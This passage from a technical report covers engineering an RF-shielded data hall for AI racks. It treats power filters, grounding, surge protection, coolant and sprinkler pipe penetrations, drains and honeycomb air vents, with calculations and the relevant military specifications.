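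Direct current needs two conductors per circuit instead of three or four, its steady voltage drives no continuous current through the filter's capacitors, and the rectifiers can stay outside the shield. But the current in each filter coil always magnetizes the core in the same direction, so the manufacturer has to design and test the filter for DC. Parsons and Jephcott warn that the resistors that discharge a filter's capacitors can interfere with the DC leakage detectors used to find ground faults.

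The available filters are rated below 800 V. Holland Shielding's two-line filters go up to 1,000 A at 500 V DC. MDL Technologies' *ML600X Series High Performance RF Power Filters* can run at up to 600 V DC, and the series goes up to 400 A. Existing filters might work if the supply were split into +400 V and −400 V around ground, with a separate filter for each side, because each capacitor would then have only 400 V between its conductor and the case. The manufacturer would have to approve that use, and at 1,000 A per conductor the hall would need 13 filters for each side.

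| | 480 V AC | 13.8 kV AC | 800 V DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum filter sets | 11 at 1,200 A | 1 at 420 A | 13 at 1,000 A |
| Conductors through the shield | 33–44 | 3 | 26 |
| Transformers or rectifiers | Outside | Transformers inside | Rectifiers outside |
| Products | Several manufacturers | Probably custom | Right current, voltage too low |

For a hall under construction now, 480 V is the sensible choice. Medium voltage would be worth a development contract if a company planned to build many such halls, because it would remove most of the crossings.

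### What the filters let through

The hall's power use can still be measured from outside a low-pass filter. In the table for the example filter, a 1 kHz signal comes out slightly stronger than it went in, and specifications that start at 14 kHz require no loss below that. If the racks pause several times a second to exchange results, anyone with a current sensor on the supply line outside can detect the pauses.

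To close this channel, the power conditioner that the SL5 draft calls for needs energy storage, such as batteries, and a controller that keeps the power drawn from the grid steady while the racks' demand varies. An ordinary uninterruptible power supply has batteries, but its input normally follows the load within moments, so it does not close the channel by itself.

The size of the energy store depends on how large and how long a change in load the operator wants to hide. If the load drops from 10 MW to 6 MW for two seconds, the store has to absorb 8 MJ, or 2.2 kWh. If the same drop lasts an hour, it has to absorb 4 MWh. The operator could instead keep the demand up with dummy work or resistors, and pay for the wasted electricity and the cooling. No store can hide the average load over weeks, because any energy it supplies has to be replaced.

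The conditioner can stand outside the shield, since ordinary filters don't block the slow pattern. But the cable between the conditioner and the shield still carries that pattern, so it has to stay in an area the operator guards. The conditioner's electronics also produce their own ripple, which the filters' capacitors have to tolerate.

### Grounding at the entry

Each filter diverts signals into its case, so the connection between the case and the shield must have extremely low impedance. Parsons and Jephcott call for far less than one milliohm if the filter is to exceed 100 dB. If all the diverted current had to cross a one-milliohm joint, the filter could not exceed about 88 dB in a 50-ohm test, however good its components were. Paint under a mounting flange could easily limit the filter in this way.

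Manufacturers and the Navy disagree about how to join the filter to the shield. EPCOS supplies gaskets and bolts so that nobody has to weld the wall, which makes later installation simple. Naval Facilities Engineering Command prefers a continuously welded metal pipe between filter and shield, and tells designers to forbid gaskets there because they don't last. The Navy's advice seems better for a hall that has to stay RF-tight for 15 or 20 years. The filter cabinets weigh up to 907 kg and need their own supports so that they don't strain the shield.

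The Navy places a TEMPEST shield's single ground connection close to the power filters, so leakage current from the capacitors has a short path to ground and a short circuit draws enough current to trip the breakers. Without a solid connection, the leakage current could raise the whole steel room to a dangerous voltage. Metal conduits outside the shield need a nonmetallic section at least 15 cm long, within 5 cm of the shield, to avoid making extra connections between the shield and the building.

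The usual grounding stud may not be enough for the reference hall. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications call for this stud, a half-inch brass or bronze bolt through the wall, only in enclosures with less than 100 m² of floor. At 600 m² and 12,000 A, the hall needs its own grounding design, and the electrical code's safety rules have to take priority over the isolation that TEMPEST engineers would like.

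### Surge arresters and the entry vault

A surge arrester sits between each incoming conductor and ground, ahead of the filter. It is a spark gap or a block of metal oxide that barely conducts at normal voltage but conducts heavily during a surge. The coil at the filter's input holds back the surge long enough for the arrester to fire. A hall that does not need to survive a nuclear pulse could use less demanding arresters, but lightning and switching surges would still destroy unprotected filters.

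The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications set the firing voltage of surge arresters on three-phase circuits at 200–250% of the normal peak, or about 780 to 980 V on a 277/480 V supply. This margin keeps a short circuit in one phase from firing the arresters on the others. Low-voltage arresters must survive a single surge of 50,000 A, and their leads must total less than 30 cm because longer leads delay the diversion of the surge. The specifications advise against fuses on arresters because a blown fuse would remove the protection without anyone noticing.

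The filters also have to withstand the current from a short circuit inside the hall until a breaker opens. A 3 MVA transformer with 6% impedance can deliver about 60,000 A into a fault at 480 V, more than the 42,000 A that the specifications require a 1,200 A filter to withstand. ETS-Lindgren's largest models are rated for 200,000 A. A buyer should calculate the fault current for the actual transformers instead of copying the specified minimum.

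Arresters, filters and breakers belong together in an entry vault, like the one in the 1980 command building. The vault is divided in two, as the filter cabinet is, with incoming cables on one side of a metal barrier and filtered cables on the other. Signals could cross from an unfiltered cable to a filtered one if the two ran side by side for even a few meters. Where the cabinets' conduits pass through the shield, welders attach a plate at least 6 mm thick that overlaps the opening by 15 cm on every side.

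Placing the vault against a long wall of the hall keeps the heavy cables short and lets electricians work on breakers and arresters without entering the hall. But the vault needs the same guards and locks as the hall, because an intruder there could attach a probe to the load-side conductors.

### Replacing a filter while the hall runs

The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications call for filters with a service life of at least 15 years, but some will fail sooner. At the STRATCOM headquarters, many failed before the building opened. The specifications require each unit to be removable and interchangeable with others of its type, but they don't describe how to change one while the rest of the building runs, so the wiring has to be designed to allow it.

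One solution is to give each group of racks two filter sets, one for each power feed. The hall would then have 22 sets, each carrying about 560 A in normal use, which also satisfies the 50% allowance for distorted current. When an electrician isolates one set, the other carries the full 1,120 A, which is within its rating if the current is undistorted. Otherwise, the operator has to slow those seven racks to about half power until the work is finished.

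Twenty-two ETS-Lindgren cabinets would take up 56 m of wall, more than half the hall's perimeter, whereas Holland Shielding's would take up about 20 m. It would be cheaper to install a single spare filter set, with switches that can connect it in place of any of the eleven working sets. The switches on the load side would go inside the shield. This reduces the total to twelve sets, but a fault in the shared switching could affect several groups of racks.

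To change a filter, an electrician opens the breakers on both sides, waits for the capacitors to discharge and grounds the terminals before touching them. The wait depends on the model. ETS-Lindgren gives less than 30 seconds, while EPCOS warns that dangerous voltages can last more than five minutes. The electrician disconnects the old filter's ground last and connects the new filter's ground first.

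Removing a faulty filter also leaves a hole in the barrier plate. If the replacement isn't ready, the electrician should bolt a metal cover over the hole at once, and the new joint needs a leak test before the filter goes back into service. An operator who installs and tests spare filters during construction can switch to one immediately and leave the faulty one in the wall, with its joints intact, until a planned shutdown.

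## Bringing cooling liquid through the shield

Filling a pipe with water lets radio waves pass through it at lower frequencies. A pipe wide enough for the reference hall's coolant blocks radio waves below about 550 MHz when it is empty, but only below about 60 MHz when it is full. At gigahertz frequencies, the water absorbs the signal. Between these ranges, there is a band where a short, wide pipe neither blocks nor absorbs enough of the signal.

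The hall needs wide pipes because it has to remove 8.5 MW in liquid. The mass flow is the heat divided by the water's specific heat and its temperature rise:

$$\frac{8{,}500\text{ kW}}{4.18\text{ kJ/kg°C} \times 10\text{ °C}} = 203\text{ kg/s}$$

That is about 204 liters a second. At 2.5 m/s, it requires one supply pipe and one return pipe, each 32 cm wide. Water with 25% propylene glycol, a common coolant for AI racks, carries slightly less heat per liter and needs about 4% more flow. If the chips could tolerate a 20 °C rise in coolant temperature, the flow would halve and the pipes would shrink to 23 cm.

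### Current on the pipe wall

A metal pipe inside the hall picks up the racks' emissions as a cable does, and they drive a current along the outside of the pipe. If the pipe passes loosely through a hole in the steel shield, the current follows it out of the building. If a weld joins the pipe to the shield all the way around, the current spreads over the shield's inner face, and the skin effect keeps it there.

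The same joint also carries current from the pipe onto the shield. IIT Research Institute calculated that if a nuclear pulse sent 1,500 A along a welded pipe, the current would spread out to about 250 A per meter of shield at a distance of one meter from the weld.

The joint between the pipe and the shield must be welded or brazed. Naval Facilities Engineering Command rules out clamps, threaded fittings and, as with power filters, gaskets, because their contact surfaces corrode. A steel collar makes welding easier because it bridges the thin shield and the thick pipe and lets the welder cut the hole less precisely.

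Small leaks elsewhere in the shield can still put a voltage on its outer face, and a metal pipe would carry the current away. Each pipe into a TEMPEST room therefore needs the same 15 cm nonconductive section outside the shield as a metal conduit. The Navy's engineers suggest thick-walled PVC or, for hot liquids, a more heat-resistant plastic called PVDF.

This isolation may not work well on a large coolant pipe, because treated water conducts electricity. At a conductivity of 0.1 siemens per meter (S/m), a plausible value for water with corrosion inhibitors, a column 15 cm long and 32 cm wide has a resistance of only 18 ohms. A plastic section 1.5 m long would raise that to 180 ohms. The official who approves the TEMPEST design should decide whether the minimum length is enough.

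### Why plastic hose can't cross the wall

Radio waves pass through plastic, so a plastic hose running through a 3 mm steel sheet leaves a hole in the shield as wide as the hose. The sheet is far too thin for the hole to act as a waveguide below cutoff. Unlike a metal pipe, a plain plastic hose carries no current along its wall, but a hose with wire reinforcement also takes a conductor through the hole.

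*MIL-HDBK-419A* allows water lines to cross the shield in either a metal pipe welded to it or an insulating pipe inside a metal tube that acts as the waveguide. The tube has to be wider than the pipe, which lowers its cutoff frequency. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications template for pulse-shielded buildings is stricter and requires hoses to change to metal pipe before they reach the shield. This rule matters in an AI hall because flexible hoses usually connect the racks to the coolant pipes. Signals can enter the water through those hoses and travel inside the metal pipe, where a weld around the outside has no effect on them.

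### How water lowers the cutoff

Radio waves travel more slowly in water than in air, so their wavelength is shorter and they fit into a narrower pipe. The cutoff frequency falls by the square root of the liquid's relative permittivity, $\varepsilon_r$, which measures how strongly its molecules respond to an electric field:

$$f_{c,\text{full}} = \frac{f_{c,\text{empty}}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}}$$

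Water's permittivity is about 78 at 25 °C and radio frequencies up to a few gigahertz, so its cutoff is almost nine times lower.

| Bore | Cutoff when empty | Cutoff when full of water |
|---|---|---|
| 32 cm | 550 MHz | 62 MHz |
| 10 cm | 1.76 GHz | 198 MHz |
| 12.7 mm (half an inch) | 13.8 GHz | 1.56 GHz |

Catalog cutoff frequencies can mislead a buyer whose pipes will carry water. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Waveguide Feed through* (2026) lists pipe penetrations with cutoffs from 13.8 GHz for a half-inch bore to 1.7 GHz for a four-inch one. Those values match the formula for empty tubes. Full of water, the four-inch pipe would have a cutoff of about 190 MHz.

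### How much the coolant absorbs

Water molecules carry a positive charge at one end and a negative charge at the other, so they turn back and forth as a radio wave passes. At gigahertz frequencies they lag behind the field, and the lag turns the wave's energy into heat. Dissolved salts and inhibitors cause further energy loss because their ions carry current.

Engineers put both losses into one number, $\varepsilon''$:

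$$\varepsilon'' = \frac{(\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_\infty)\,2\pi f\tau}{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2} + \frac{\sigma}{2\pi f\varepsilon_0}$$

Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the permittivity at low frequency (78.4 for water at 25 °C), $\varepsilon_\infty$ is its value far above the frequencies that matter here (5.2), $\tau$ is the time the molecules take to turn (8.3 picoseconds), $\sigma$ is the conductivity and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant, $8.85 \times 10^{-12}$ farads per meter. When the loss is moderate, the absorption in decibels per meter is

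$$A = 8.69 \times \frac{2\pi f}{c} \times \frac{\varepsilon''}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon'}}$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the permittivity at the frequency in question. The next table uses the exact version of this formula.

| Frequency | Very pure water | Treated water, 0.1 S/m | Water with 25% glycol, 0.1 S/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 0.4 dB/m | 19 dB/m | 20 dB/m |
| 1 GHz | 39 dB/m | 58 dB/m | 90 dB/m |
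| 10 GHz | 3,300 dB/m | 3,400 dB/m | 4,500 dB/m |

The constants for water are standard laboratory values, so the pure-water column should be accurate to within a few percent. The glycol column is a rough estimate that assumes a low-frequency permittivity of 70 and molecules that take about twice as long to turn as those in pure water. A designer should replace these assumptions with the coolant supplier's measurements.

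At 1 GHz, pure water absorbs about a third less at 40 °C than at 25 °C. Treated water absorbs only about a tenth less, because its dissolved ions conduct better at the higher temperature.

### Where neither effect is enough

Suppose the 32 cm pipe crosses the shield as a straight metal section five diameters long, or 1.6 m, which is the minimum length in the military templates. The combined effect of cutoff and absorption is:

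| Frequency | Very pure water | Treated water |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MHz | 140 dB | 141 dB |
| 50 MHz | 93 dB | 101 dB |
| 100 MHz | under 1 dB | 38 dB |
| 200 MHz | 3 dB | 34 dB |
| 1 GHz | 63 dB | 93 dB |
| 2 GHz | 250 dB | 280 dB |

With treated water, the pipe attenuates the signal by less than 100 dB from about 50 MHz to 1.1 GHz. With pure water, this range extends to about 1.3 GHz, and the pipe hardly weakens the signal around 100 MHz.

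These figures are calculations for a signal already in the water. The signal would lose some strength on entering, since water reflects much of a radio wave that reaches it from air. The loss depends on the hoses, manifolds and pumps, and a designer would have to measure it on the real equipment before relying on it.

The results also show that the pipe's attenuation depends on water chemistry. Refilling the loop with very pure water would reduce the attenuation at 200 MHz from 34 dB to 3 dB. Draining the pipe would be worse at high frequencies, because the absorption would disappear and everything above 550 MHz could pass. The pipe's performance should therefore not depend on the coolant's conductivity or on the pipe being full.

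### What the military templates require

The pulse template from the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications accounts for water's effect on the cutoff. It allows compressed-air pipes up to 100 mm wide but requires openings for water to be less than 13.4 mm wide, to keep the cutoff above 1.5 GHz. The ratio between the two limits is close to the factor of nine by which water lowers the cutoff.

The water limit is recent. The US Army Corps of Engineers' earlier template, *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), which the 2026 one replaced, allowed a 100 mm bore for every kind of pipe. At the minimum length of half a meter, a pipe that wide full of treated water would provide only about 14 dB of attenuation at 350 MHz. Older pulse-shielded buildings may well have passed their tests because their water ran in closed metal pipes on the inside, which kept signals out of the water. Those passes are weak evidence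 that a wide coolant pipe connected to racks by hoses would be safe.

The 2026 template also requires steel at least 3.2 mm thick, an unbroken length of at least five diameters, and a continuous weld or braze around the pipe. At least one sample from each supplier of piping arrays (groups of narrow channels in one assembly) must pass a factory test.

Even these rules do not suit an AI hall, because they are designed for protection only up to 1 GHz. They allow a 13.4 mm tube to be as short as 67 mm. Filled with pure water, that tube would provide only about 15 dB of shielding at 1.8 GHz, because the wave can travel along it at that frequency and 67 mm of water does not absorb enough of the wave. The tube would need to be about 45 cm long to reach 100 dB. The half-inch penetration in ETS-Lindgren's catalog is 15 cm long, which would give about 38 dB at the frequency where its shielding is weakest.

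The current template for small TEMPEST rooms is *TEMPEST Demountable, Transportable, Modular Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), from the Naval Facilities Engineering Command (NAVFAC). It sets a default of 60 dB up to 18 GHz but has no separate limit for water. Its only guidance on pipe width is that pipes wider than 100 mm may need an insert. An empty 100 mm pipe lets radio waves through above 1.76 GHz, so keeping pipes within that width is not enough to achieve 60 dB at 18 GHz.

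The rest of the protection comes from what NAVFAC calls a closed metal piping system. The pipe walls must be metal, and every coupling must be welded, threaded or flanged with a radio-frequency gasket so that it conducts. Workers who open an oversized pipe for maintenance must fit metal covers over the openings. Similarly, under the Navy's 1988 handbook, a pipe wider than the half-inch limit may not need an insert if welded, brazed or tightly threaded pipe runs all the way from the wall to the equipment.

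### Ways to carry 200 liters a second

A designer has four practical ways to close the gap. The next table gives the length of metal pipe needed for 100 dB of attenuation at every frequency up to 10 GHz when the pipe is full. Where several pipes or tubes run side by side, the lengths include a cautious allowance for their radio leakage adding in phase. The pressure drops are for flow in one direction at about 2.5 m/s, using the lengths for treated water.

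| Method | Length, treated water | Length, very pure water | Blocks 10 GHz when empty | Pressure drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 32 cm pipe with a long metal run | 4.8 m | 260 m | No | Under 1 kPa |
| Eleven 10 cm pipes | 4.3 m | 30 m | No | About 6 kPa |
| 640 half-inch tubes in one housing | 0.6 m | 0.65 m | Yes | About 8 kPa |
| Heat exchanger with closed metal pipes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes | Typically tens of kPa |

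**A long metal run** is the simplest choice. It adds almost no resistance to the flow, has nothing to clog, and needs only one weld at the wall in each direction. But the 4.8 m figure depends on the salts in the water. The whole run must also be closed metal, because a plastic joint, sight glass or rubber expansion bellows would let signals in or out partway along.

**Eleven narrower pipes** let an operator shut one for repair and keep most of the flow. They improve the shielding only modestly, because the cutoff rises to about 200 MHz, where pure water still absorbs little. The gap in the shielding therefore remains, but at higher frequencies. Counting both flow directions, the wall also needs 22 circular welds instead of two, and their total length grows from about 2 m to 7 m.

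**A bundle of tubes** solves the problem because each tube's cutoff is high enough for the water to absorb the frequencies above it. At 1.9 GHz, the weakest point for half-inch tubes, pure water provides about 250 dB per meter. The tubes would need to be about 65 cm long, or 41 cm without the allowance for many tubes. About 640 tubes would carry the flow at 2.5 m/s inside a housing some 40 cm wide. They would also block 10 GHz when dry, since their empty cutoff is 13.8 GHz.

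The Navy's handbook describes smaller inserts built on the same principle, either metal honeycombs or disks with clusters of drilled holes. Installers solder, braze or weld them into the pipe. The handbook warns designers to allow for the drop in pressure. In the reference hall, pushing 204 liters a second against an extra 8 kPa takes less than 2 kW of hydraulic power in each direction, which is minor compared with the 10 MW the computers use.

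Fouling is a bigger concern than pressure. Scale or debris in the tubes would restrict the flow to every rack, so the bundle needs a strainer upstream and a pressure gauge on each side. Filters fine enough to protect the narrow channels in the racks' cold plates (the metal blocks that take heat from the chips) would easily protect half-inch tubes. Staff can open the strainers for cleaning without weakening the shield, because the bundle stays in place as the barrier.

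The housing needs about 1,300 sealed tube ends in each direction, which is too much delicate work for a building site. Factories already make similar bundles for heat exchangers. A manufacturer could test the bundle empty, full of the actual coolant and partly full before shipping it, so that only the welds around the housing would need checking on site.

**A heat exchanger** keeps the outside water separate from the racks' coolant. The outside water enters and leaves through welded pipes and flows along one side of thin metal plates, while the coolant flows along the other. If every joint in the outside loop is sealed metal to metal, the water in it is electrically outside the shield, even where the pipes run through the hall. The pipe walls and plates in effect become part of the shield, so the pipes can be as wide as the flow requires.

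By the usual formulas, a stainless-steel plate 0.4 mm thick would weaken a 100 MHz signal by more than 130 dB. The joints are the weak point, as they are in the shield itself. A designer should choose brazed or welded plates, because many cheaper exchangers have rubber gaskets between the plates, which leave long slits that radio waves can pass through. The designer must also treat thermometers, pressure sensors, air vents and valve stems on the outside loop as penetrations, even when they are several meters inside the hall.

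The coolant must also be a few degrees warmer than the water for heat to flow across the exchanger. Many liquid-cooled halls have exchangers anyway, to keep dirty building water away from the cold plates, so the shield may not add to this temperature loss. An operator can also manage fouling more easily by dividing the load among several exchangers and isolating one for cleaning.

For the reference hall, the tube bundle is the safest main barrier because its shielding does not depend on water chemistry or on how carefully valves are later replaced. If the design already includes heat exchangers inside the hall, closed metal pipes between them and the bundle would add a second barrier at modest cost.

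Buyers should also check that a catalog product suits the water temperature. ETS-Lindgren's *Waveguide Feed-Thru* describes a pipe penetration for ordinary water lines and fire suppression but rules it out for chilled water, possibly because of condensation on the cold metal. Many AI racks accept fairly warm coolant, which would avoid condensation, but the manufacturer would still have to confirm that the part suits the hall's coolant temperature and pressure.

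### Sprinkler pipes

Installers often join large sprinkler pipes with rubber-gasketed couplings that don't conduct electricity, so signals inside the hall can enter the pipe at each joint. Naval Facilities Engineering Command therefore requires an insert where such a pipe crosses the shield.

The insert must let enough water reach the sprinklers. If a fire requires 30 liters a second through a 100 mm pipe, the insert would need about 62 half-inch tubes to match the pipe's cross-sectional area. At 65 cm long, the tubes would reduce the water pressure by roughly 20 kPa. A fire engineer can include that loss in the pressure calculation, but also has to consider what happens if rust from old pipes blocks the tubes. An accessible strainer and regular flow tests would reduce that risk.

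Many data halls keep their sprinkler pipes full of air until a detector senses a fire, so that a damaged sprinkler doesn't soak the equipment. The tubes therefore have to block radio waves whether they hold air or water, and half-inch tubes of this length do. Fire rules may also require heat-resistant material around the plastic isolating section outside the shield, because the plastic could melt and cut off the water.

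### Drains

If a broken main coolant pipe kept delivering its full 204 liters a second, the water on the reference hall's welded floor would rise by about 2 cm a minute. No ordinary floor drain could remove water that fast, so the hall needs leak detectors and fast shutoff valves. A heat exchanger also limits flooding, because a burst hose could release only the coolant in the inner loop, unless an automatic refill valve kept topping it up.

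The 1980 command building's drains would not suit an AI hall. Its plans show a three-inch floor drain and metal sleeves up to six inches wide, which hold plastic pipes for sewage and air-conditioner condensation. The design had to block signals only up to 100 MHz. Even when empty, a six-inch sleeve lets signals through above about 1.15 GHz, and a three-inch drain does so above 2.3 GHz.

Drains are also usually too short to provide much protection beyond the opening, so the Navy's engineers generally require an insert in them. The water in a drain's trap is a poor substitute because ten centimeters of it would absorb only about 24 dB at 2.5 GHz, and it provides no shielding once it evaporates.

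In a normally dry drain, half-inch holes through a metal block 57 mm deep would each attenuate a 10 GHz signal by 100 dB. The block would need to be deeper if it had many holes or if the drain often ran full. Dirt will collect in the holes, so the drain needs a removable basket above them. Before work starts, the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require detailed drawings of every floor drain and cleanout, showing its welds and sewer connection. For a hall with a welded floor, the builder needs those drawings before pouring the concrete, because the pipe and the outer side of the joint will be out of reach afterward.

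## Letting air and optical fiber through the shield

Blowing the reference hall's air-borne heat outdoors would take about 20 m² each of intake and exhaust vent. If coolers inside the shield transfer that heat to water instead, two vents 60 cm square are enough. Even thousands of optical fibers take up very little of the wall. The few copper wires still needed for alarms and controls require more thought.

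### How much vent the hall needs

Air carries much less heat than water. If it warms by 12 °C as it passes through the racks, removing 1.5 MW takes

$$\frac{1{,}500\text{ kW}}{1.2\text{ kg/m}^3 \times 1.005\text{ kJ/kg°C} \times 12\text{ °C}} = 104\text{ m}^3\text{/s}$$

That airflow would replace all the air in the hall every 35 seconds. At 1,000 feet a minute, or about 5 m/s, it needs 20 m² of vent for intake and the same for exhaust. A hall that used air to remove all 10 MW would need about 690 m³/s of air and 136 m² of vent each way. Each vent would fill three quarters of one of the hall's long walls, and the two together would replace 15% of the steel.

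The alternative is to put air handlers inside the shield. An air handler is a cabinet in which a fan blows warm air from the racks across a coil of water pipe, and the cooled air returns to the racks. The same 104 m³/s circulates, but none of it has to cross the wall. The water carries the heat out through the kind of pipe penetration that the racks' coolant already needs.

Only fresh air then crosses the shield. One room volume an hour is 1 m³/s, several times what 20 technicians need to breathe. The surplus can keep the hall at a slightly higher pressure than the corridor so that dust doesn't drift in.

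| | All heat in air | 1.5 MW in outside air | Air handlers inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air crossing the shield | 690 m³/s | 104 m³/s | 1 m³/s |
| Vent area each way | 136 m² | 20 m² | 0.36 m² |
| Honeycomb cells each way | 7 million | 1 million | 18,000 |
| Joint around the vents, both ways | 1,800 m | 270 m | 5 m |

We assumed hexagonal cells 4.8 mm across to calculate the cell counts and panels 60 cm square to calculate the joint lengths. For comparison, the seals on the hall's six shielded doors total 46 m.

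Air handlers raise the flow of water through the shield from 204 to about 240 liters a second, which takes about 115 more half-inch tubes in each direction. The extra water may also need its own loop, because a coil has to be colder than the air it cools, while many racks can use coolant warmer than a comfortable room. If the water stays above the air's dew point, no moisture condenses on the coils and they need no drain through the floor. The fresh air should therefore be dry before it enters.

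Technicians also have to enter the secure hall to service the fans, and replacement coils have to fit through its doors. These drawbacks are minor compared with the benefit of removing 98% of the vent area. The fire engineer should still check the small vents, because a fire system that floods the room with gas may need a larger opening to relieve the pressure.

### Honeycomb vents

Each cell in a honeycomb vent is a small waveguide below cutoff. Thin walls leave most of the opening free for air, and solder joins every cell to its neighbors.

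Take a cell 4.8 mm across and 25 mm deep, and treat it as a round tube. Its cutoff is 175.7/4.8, or 36.6 GHz. At 10 GHz, the attenuation is

$$32 \times \frac{25}{4.8} \times \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{10}{36.6}\right)^2} = 160\text{ dB}$$

The formula for a square duct of the same width gives 135 dB, and a hexagonal cell falls between the two. *MIL-HDBK-419A* uses a cutoff of 32 GHz for this size of cell and recommends using the cell only up to a third of that, 10.7 GHz. That is just enough for a 10 GHz requirement, but the recommended limit for a quarter-inch (6.4 mm) cell, 8 GHz, is too low.

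A cell's depth matters as much as its width. The pulse template in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications lets the designer choose cells 3.17, 4.76 or 6.35 mm wide and panels 12.7, 19 or 25.4 mm thick, but some combinations break the template's rule that a cell must be at least five times as long as it is wide. A 4.76 mm cell in the thinnest panel would provide only 82 dB of attenuation at 10 GHz, even by the generous formula for a round tube.

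### Why a whole panel leaks more than one cell

Signals that get through the cells of a honeycomb can reinforce one another on the other side. Electronic Design's *Shielding*, an article on waveguide penetrations, explains that openings less than half a wavelength apart do not act independently. Half a wavelength at 10 GHz is 15 mm, and every cell in a honeycomb has neighbors much closer than that.

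Interference Technology's *Large aperture arrays can present special shielding challenges* subtracts $20\log_{10} n$ decibels of attenuation for $n$ holes, which is the loss if the fields from all the holes add exactly in step. Ten cells would lose 20 dB. A million cells, as in a 20 m² vent, would lose 120 dB, reducing the 160 dB in the example to 40 dB. With enough cells the rule leaves no attenuation at all, which can't be right for a panel made of tubes that each block the wave.

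The rule fails for large panels because each cell receives only the part of the wave that falls on its own opening. A larger panel lets more through, but so would a larger open hole. Bereuter and Chang (1982), in *Shielding Effectiveness of Metallic Honeycombs*, calculated the shielding of infinite metal honeycombs and derived a simple formula for the field that gets through, so even an endless array of cells has a definite attenuation.

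Vent area still matters because an eavesdropper picks up the total leakage. If the field inside the hall is equally strong at every vent, a 20 m² vent leaks about 57 times as much power as a 0.36 m² vent with honeycomb of the same quality. Putting the air handlers inside therefore reduces leakage through the vents by about 18 dB.

Published figures for whole panels vary widely. *MIL-HDBK-419A* gives 45 to 57 dB for a panel with smaller and shallower cells, which is more than 70 dB below the result of the single-cell formula. ETS-Lindgren's data sheet *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026) rates a steel honeycomb with 4.76 mm cells at 120 dB from 1 to 18 GHz. It doesn't give the cell depth or describe the test, so a buyer should ask for the test report and check how the panel was mounted.

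The joint between the vent and the wall is usually the weakest point, according to ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Shielded Waveguide Air Vents*, an older sheet. For a thick steel shield, the company recommends welding a vent with an angle-iron frame to the wall. Tin-lead solder holds the honeycomb in its frame, and the solder joint has to stay below 150 °C during welding. To limit the heat, the welder works in short, separated lengths, then fills the gaps until the weld is continuous. A heavier frame also helps by carrying heat away from the solder.

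Where welding is impractical, the company accepts a gasket of Monel (a nickel-copper alloy) or tin-coated metal, with fasteners no more than 10 cm apart. That spacing is more than three wavelengths at 10 GHz, so the shielding between fasteners depends entirely on the gasket. For filter-cabinet covers, NAVFAC limits screw spacing to about a tenth of a wavelength. Applied to vents at 10 GHz, that limit would require a screw every 3 mm, which is a good reason to weld them instead.

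A metal duct into a TEMPEST room needs the same 15 cm nonconductive section as a metal pipe. ETS-Lindgren recommends a collar of rubber, canvas or wood between the duct and the vent. No wire or metal rod may pass through the vent's cells, which rules out a common type of louver operated by a rod from the other side of the vent.

### Two studies of honeycomb

*Evaluation of Local Loss Coefficients for Different Waveguide-Below-Cutoff (WBC) Arrays* (Pang and Chae, 2017) compared cell shapes for vents in Korean buildings that must withstand a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Pang and Chae calculated how deep a cell must be to provide 80 dB of shielding up to 1.5 GHz, then simulated airflow through square and hexagonal arrays in a duct 300 mm square. The cells were 30 mm across, with walls 1.5 mm thick.

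| Cell | Depth for 80 dB | Airflow loss coefficient at 80 dB | At 140 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, 30 mm diameter | 59.1 mm | – | – |
| Square, 30 mm sides | 69.6 mm | 0.144 | 0.239 |
| Hexagonal, 30 mm corner to corner | 55.8 mm | 0.121 | 0.207 |

The loss coefficient is the pressure drop divided by $\rho v^2/2$, where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $v$ its speed. At 5 m/s, the pressure drop across the 80 dB arrays would be about 1.8 Pa with hexagonal cells and 2.1 Pa with square ones. Raising the requirement to 140 dB makes the hexagonal cells deeper and increases their pressure drop by 71%.

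Pang and Chae's comparison is biased toward hexagons, the shape they conclude is best. A hexagon 30 mm from corner to corner has only 65% of the open area of a 30 mm square, and a smaller opening of any shape needs less depth. A hexagon with the same area as the square would need a depth of roughly 69 mm, almost exactly what the square needs. Its airflow advantage is small, at 11 to 16%.

The depths look too short for a cautious designer. They come from a modified formula, while the standard formula for a single tube gives only about 60 dB at 1.5 GHz for each of the three cells. Cells this wide would also let 10 GHz signals through, so the study is more useful for its airflow results than for choosing cell sizes for an AI hall.

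Faust and Aloi, in *Analysis, Modeling, and Measurement of Shielding Effectiveness for a Cylindrical Waveguide*, measured a tube closer to the right size. They wanted to pass coolant into a shielded test room, and bought a tube with a nominal bore of 25.4 mm and a 14-cell honeycomb insert 25.4 mm deep. They placed one antenna a meter outside the room and another a meter inside, and measured the signal through the air-filled tube from 18 to 34 GHz.

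The cutoff was much lower than the researchers expected. According to the catalog, the cells were 6.35 mm from corner to corner, which gives a cutoff of 29.8 GHz. The researchers first looked for a fault in their equipment, then measured three of the cells, which averaged 7.47 mm and differed from one another. The corrected cutoff was 25.3 GHz. The same 18% error in the reference hall's 4.8 mm cells would reduce their calculated attenuation at 10 GHz from 160 to 134 dB. An inspector could catch this error with a caliper in a few minutes.

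Faust and Aloi also tested a formula that adds $10\log_{10} n$ decibels for $n$ cells, because dividing one opening into many smaller ones should let less through. For 14 cells it adds 11.5 dB, whereas the rule in Interference Technology subtracts 23 dB. The formula compares the cells with a single undivided opening, while the rule compares them with a single small cell. Above the cutoff, the measured loss averaged 8.2 dB, within the error of the equipment. Below it, where a shield has to work, the formula predicted more shielding than either the measurements or a computer simulation showed, so a designer shouldn't add decibels for the number of cells.

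### Air resistance

Smaller cells resist airflow more, so the military templates limit the pressure drop across a vent. The limits have changed, and they differ between pulse shields and TEMPEST rooms.

| Template | Air speed | Maximum drop | ETS-Lindgren's 4.76 mm honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse shield, 2007 | 5 m/s | 2.5 Pa | 12 Pa |
| Pulse shield, 2026 | 5 m/s | 25 Pa | 12 Pa |
| Small TEMPEST room, 2026 | 3 m/s | 5 Pa | 6 Pa |

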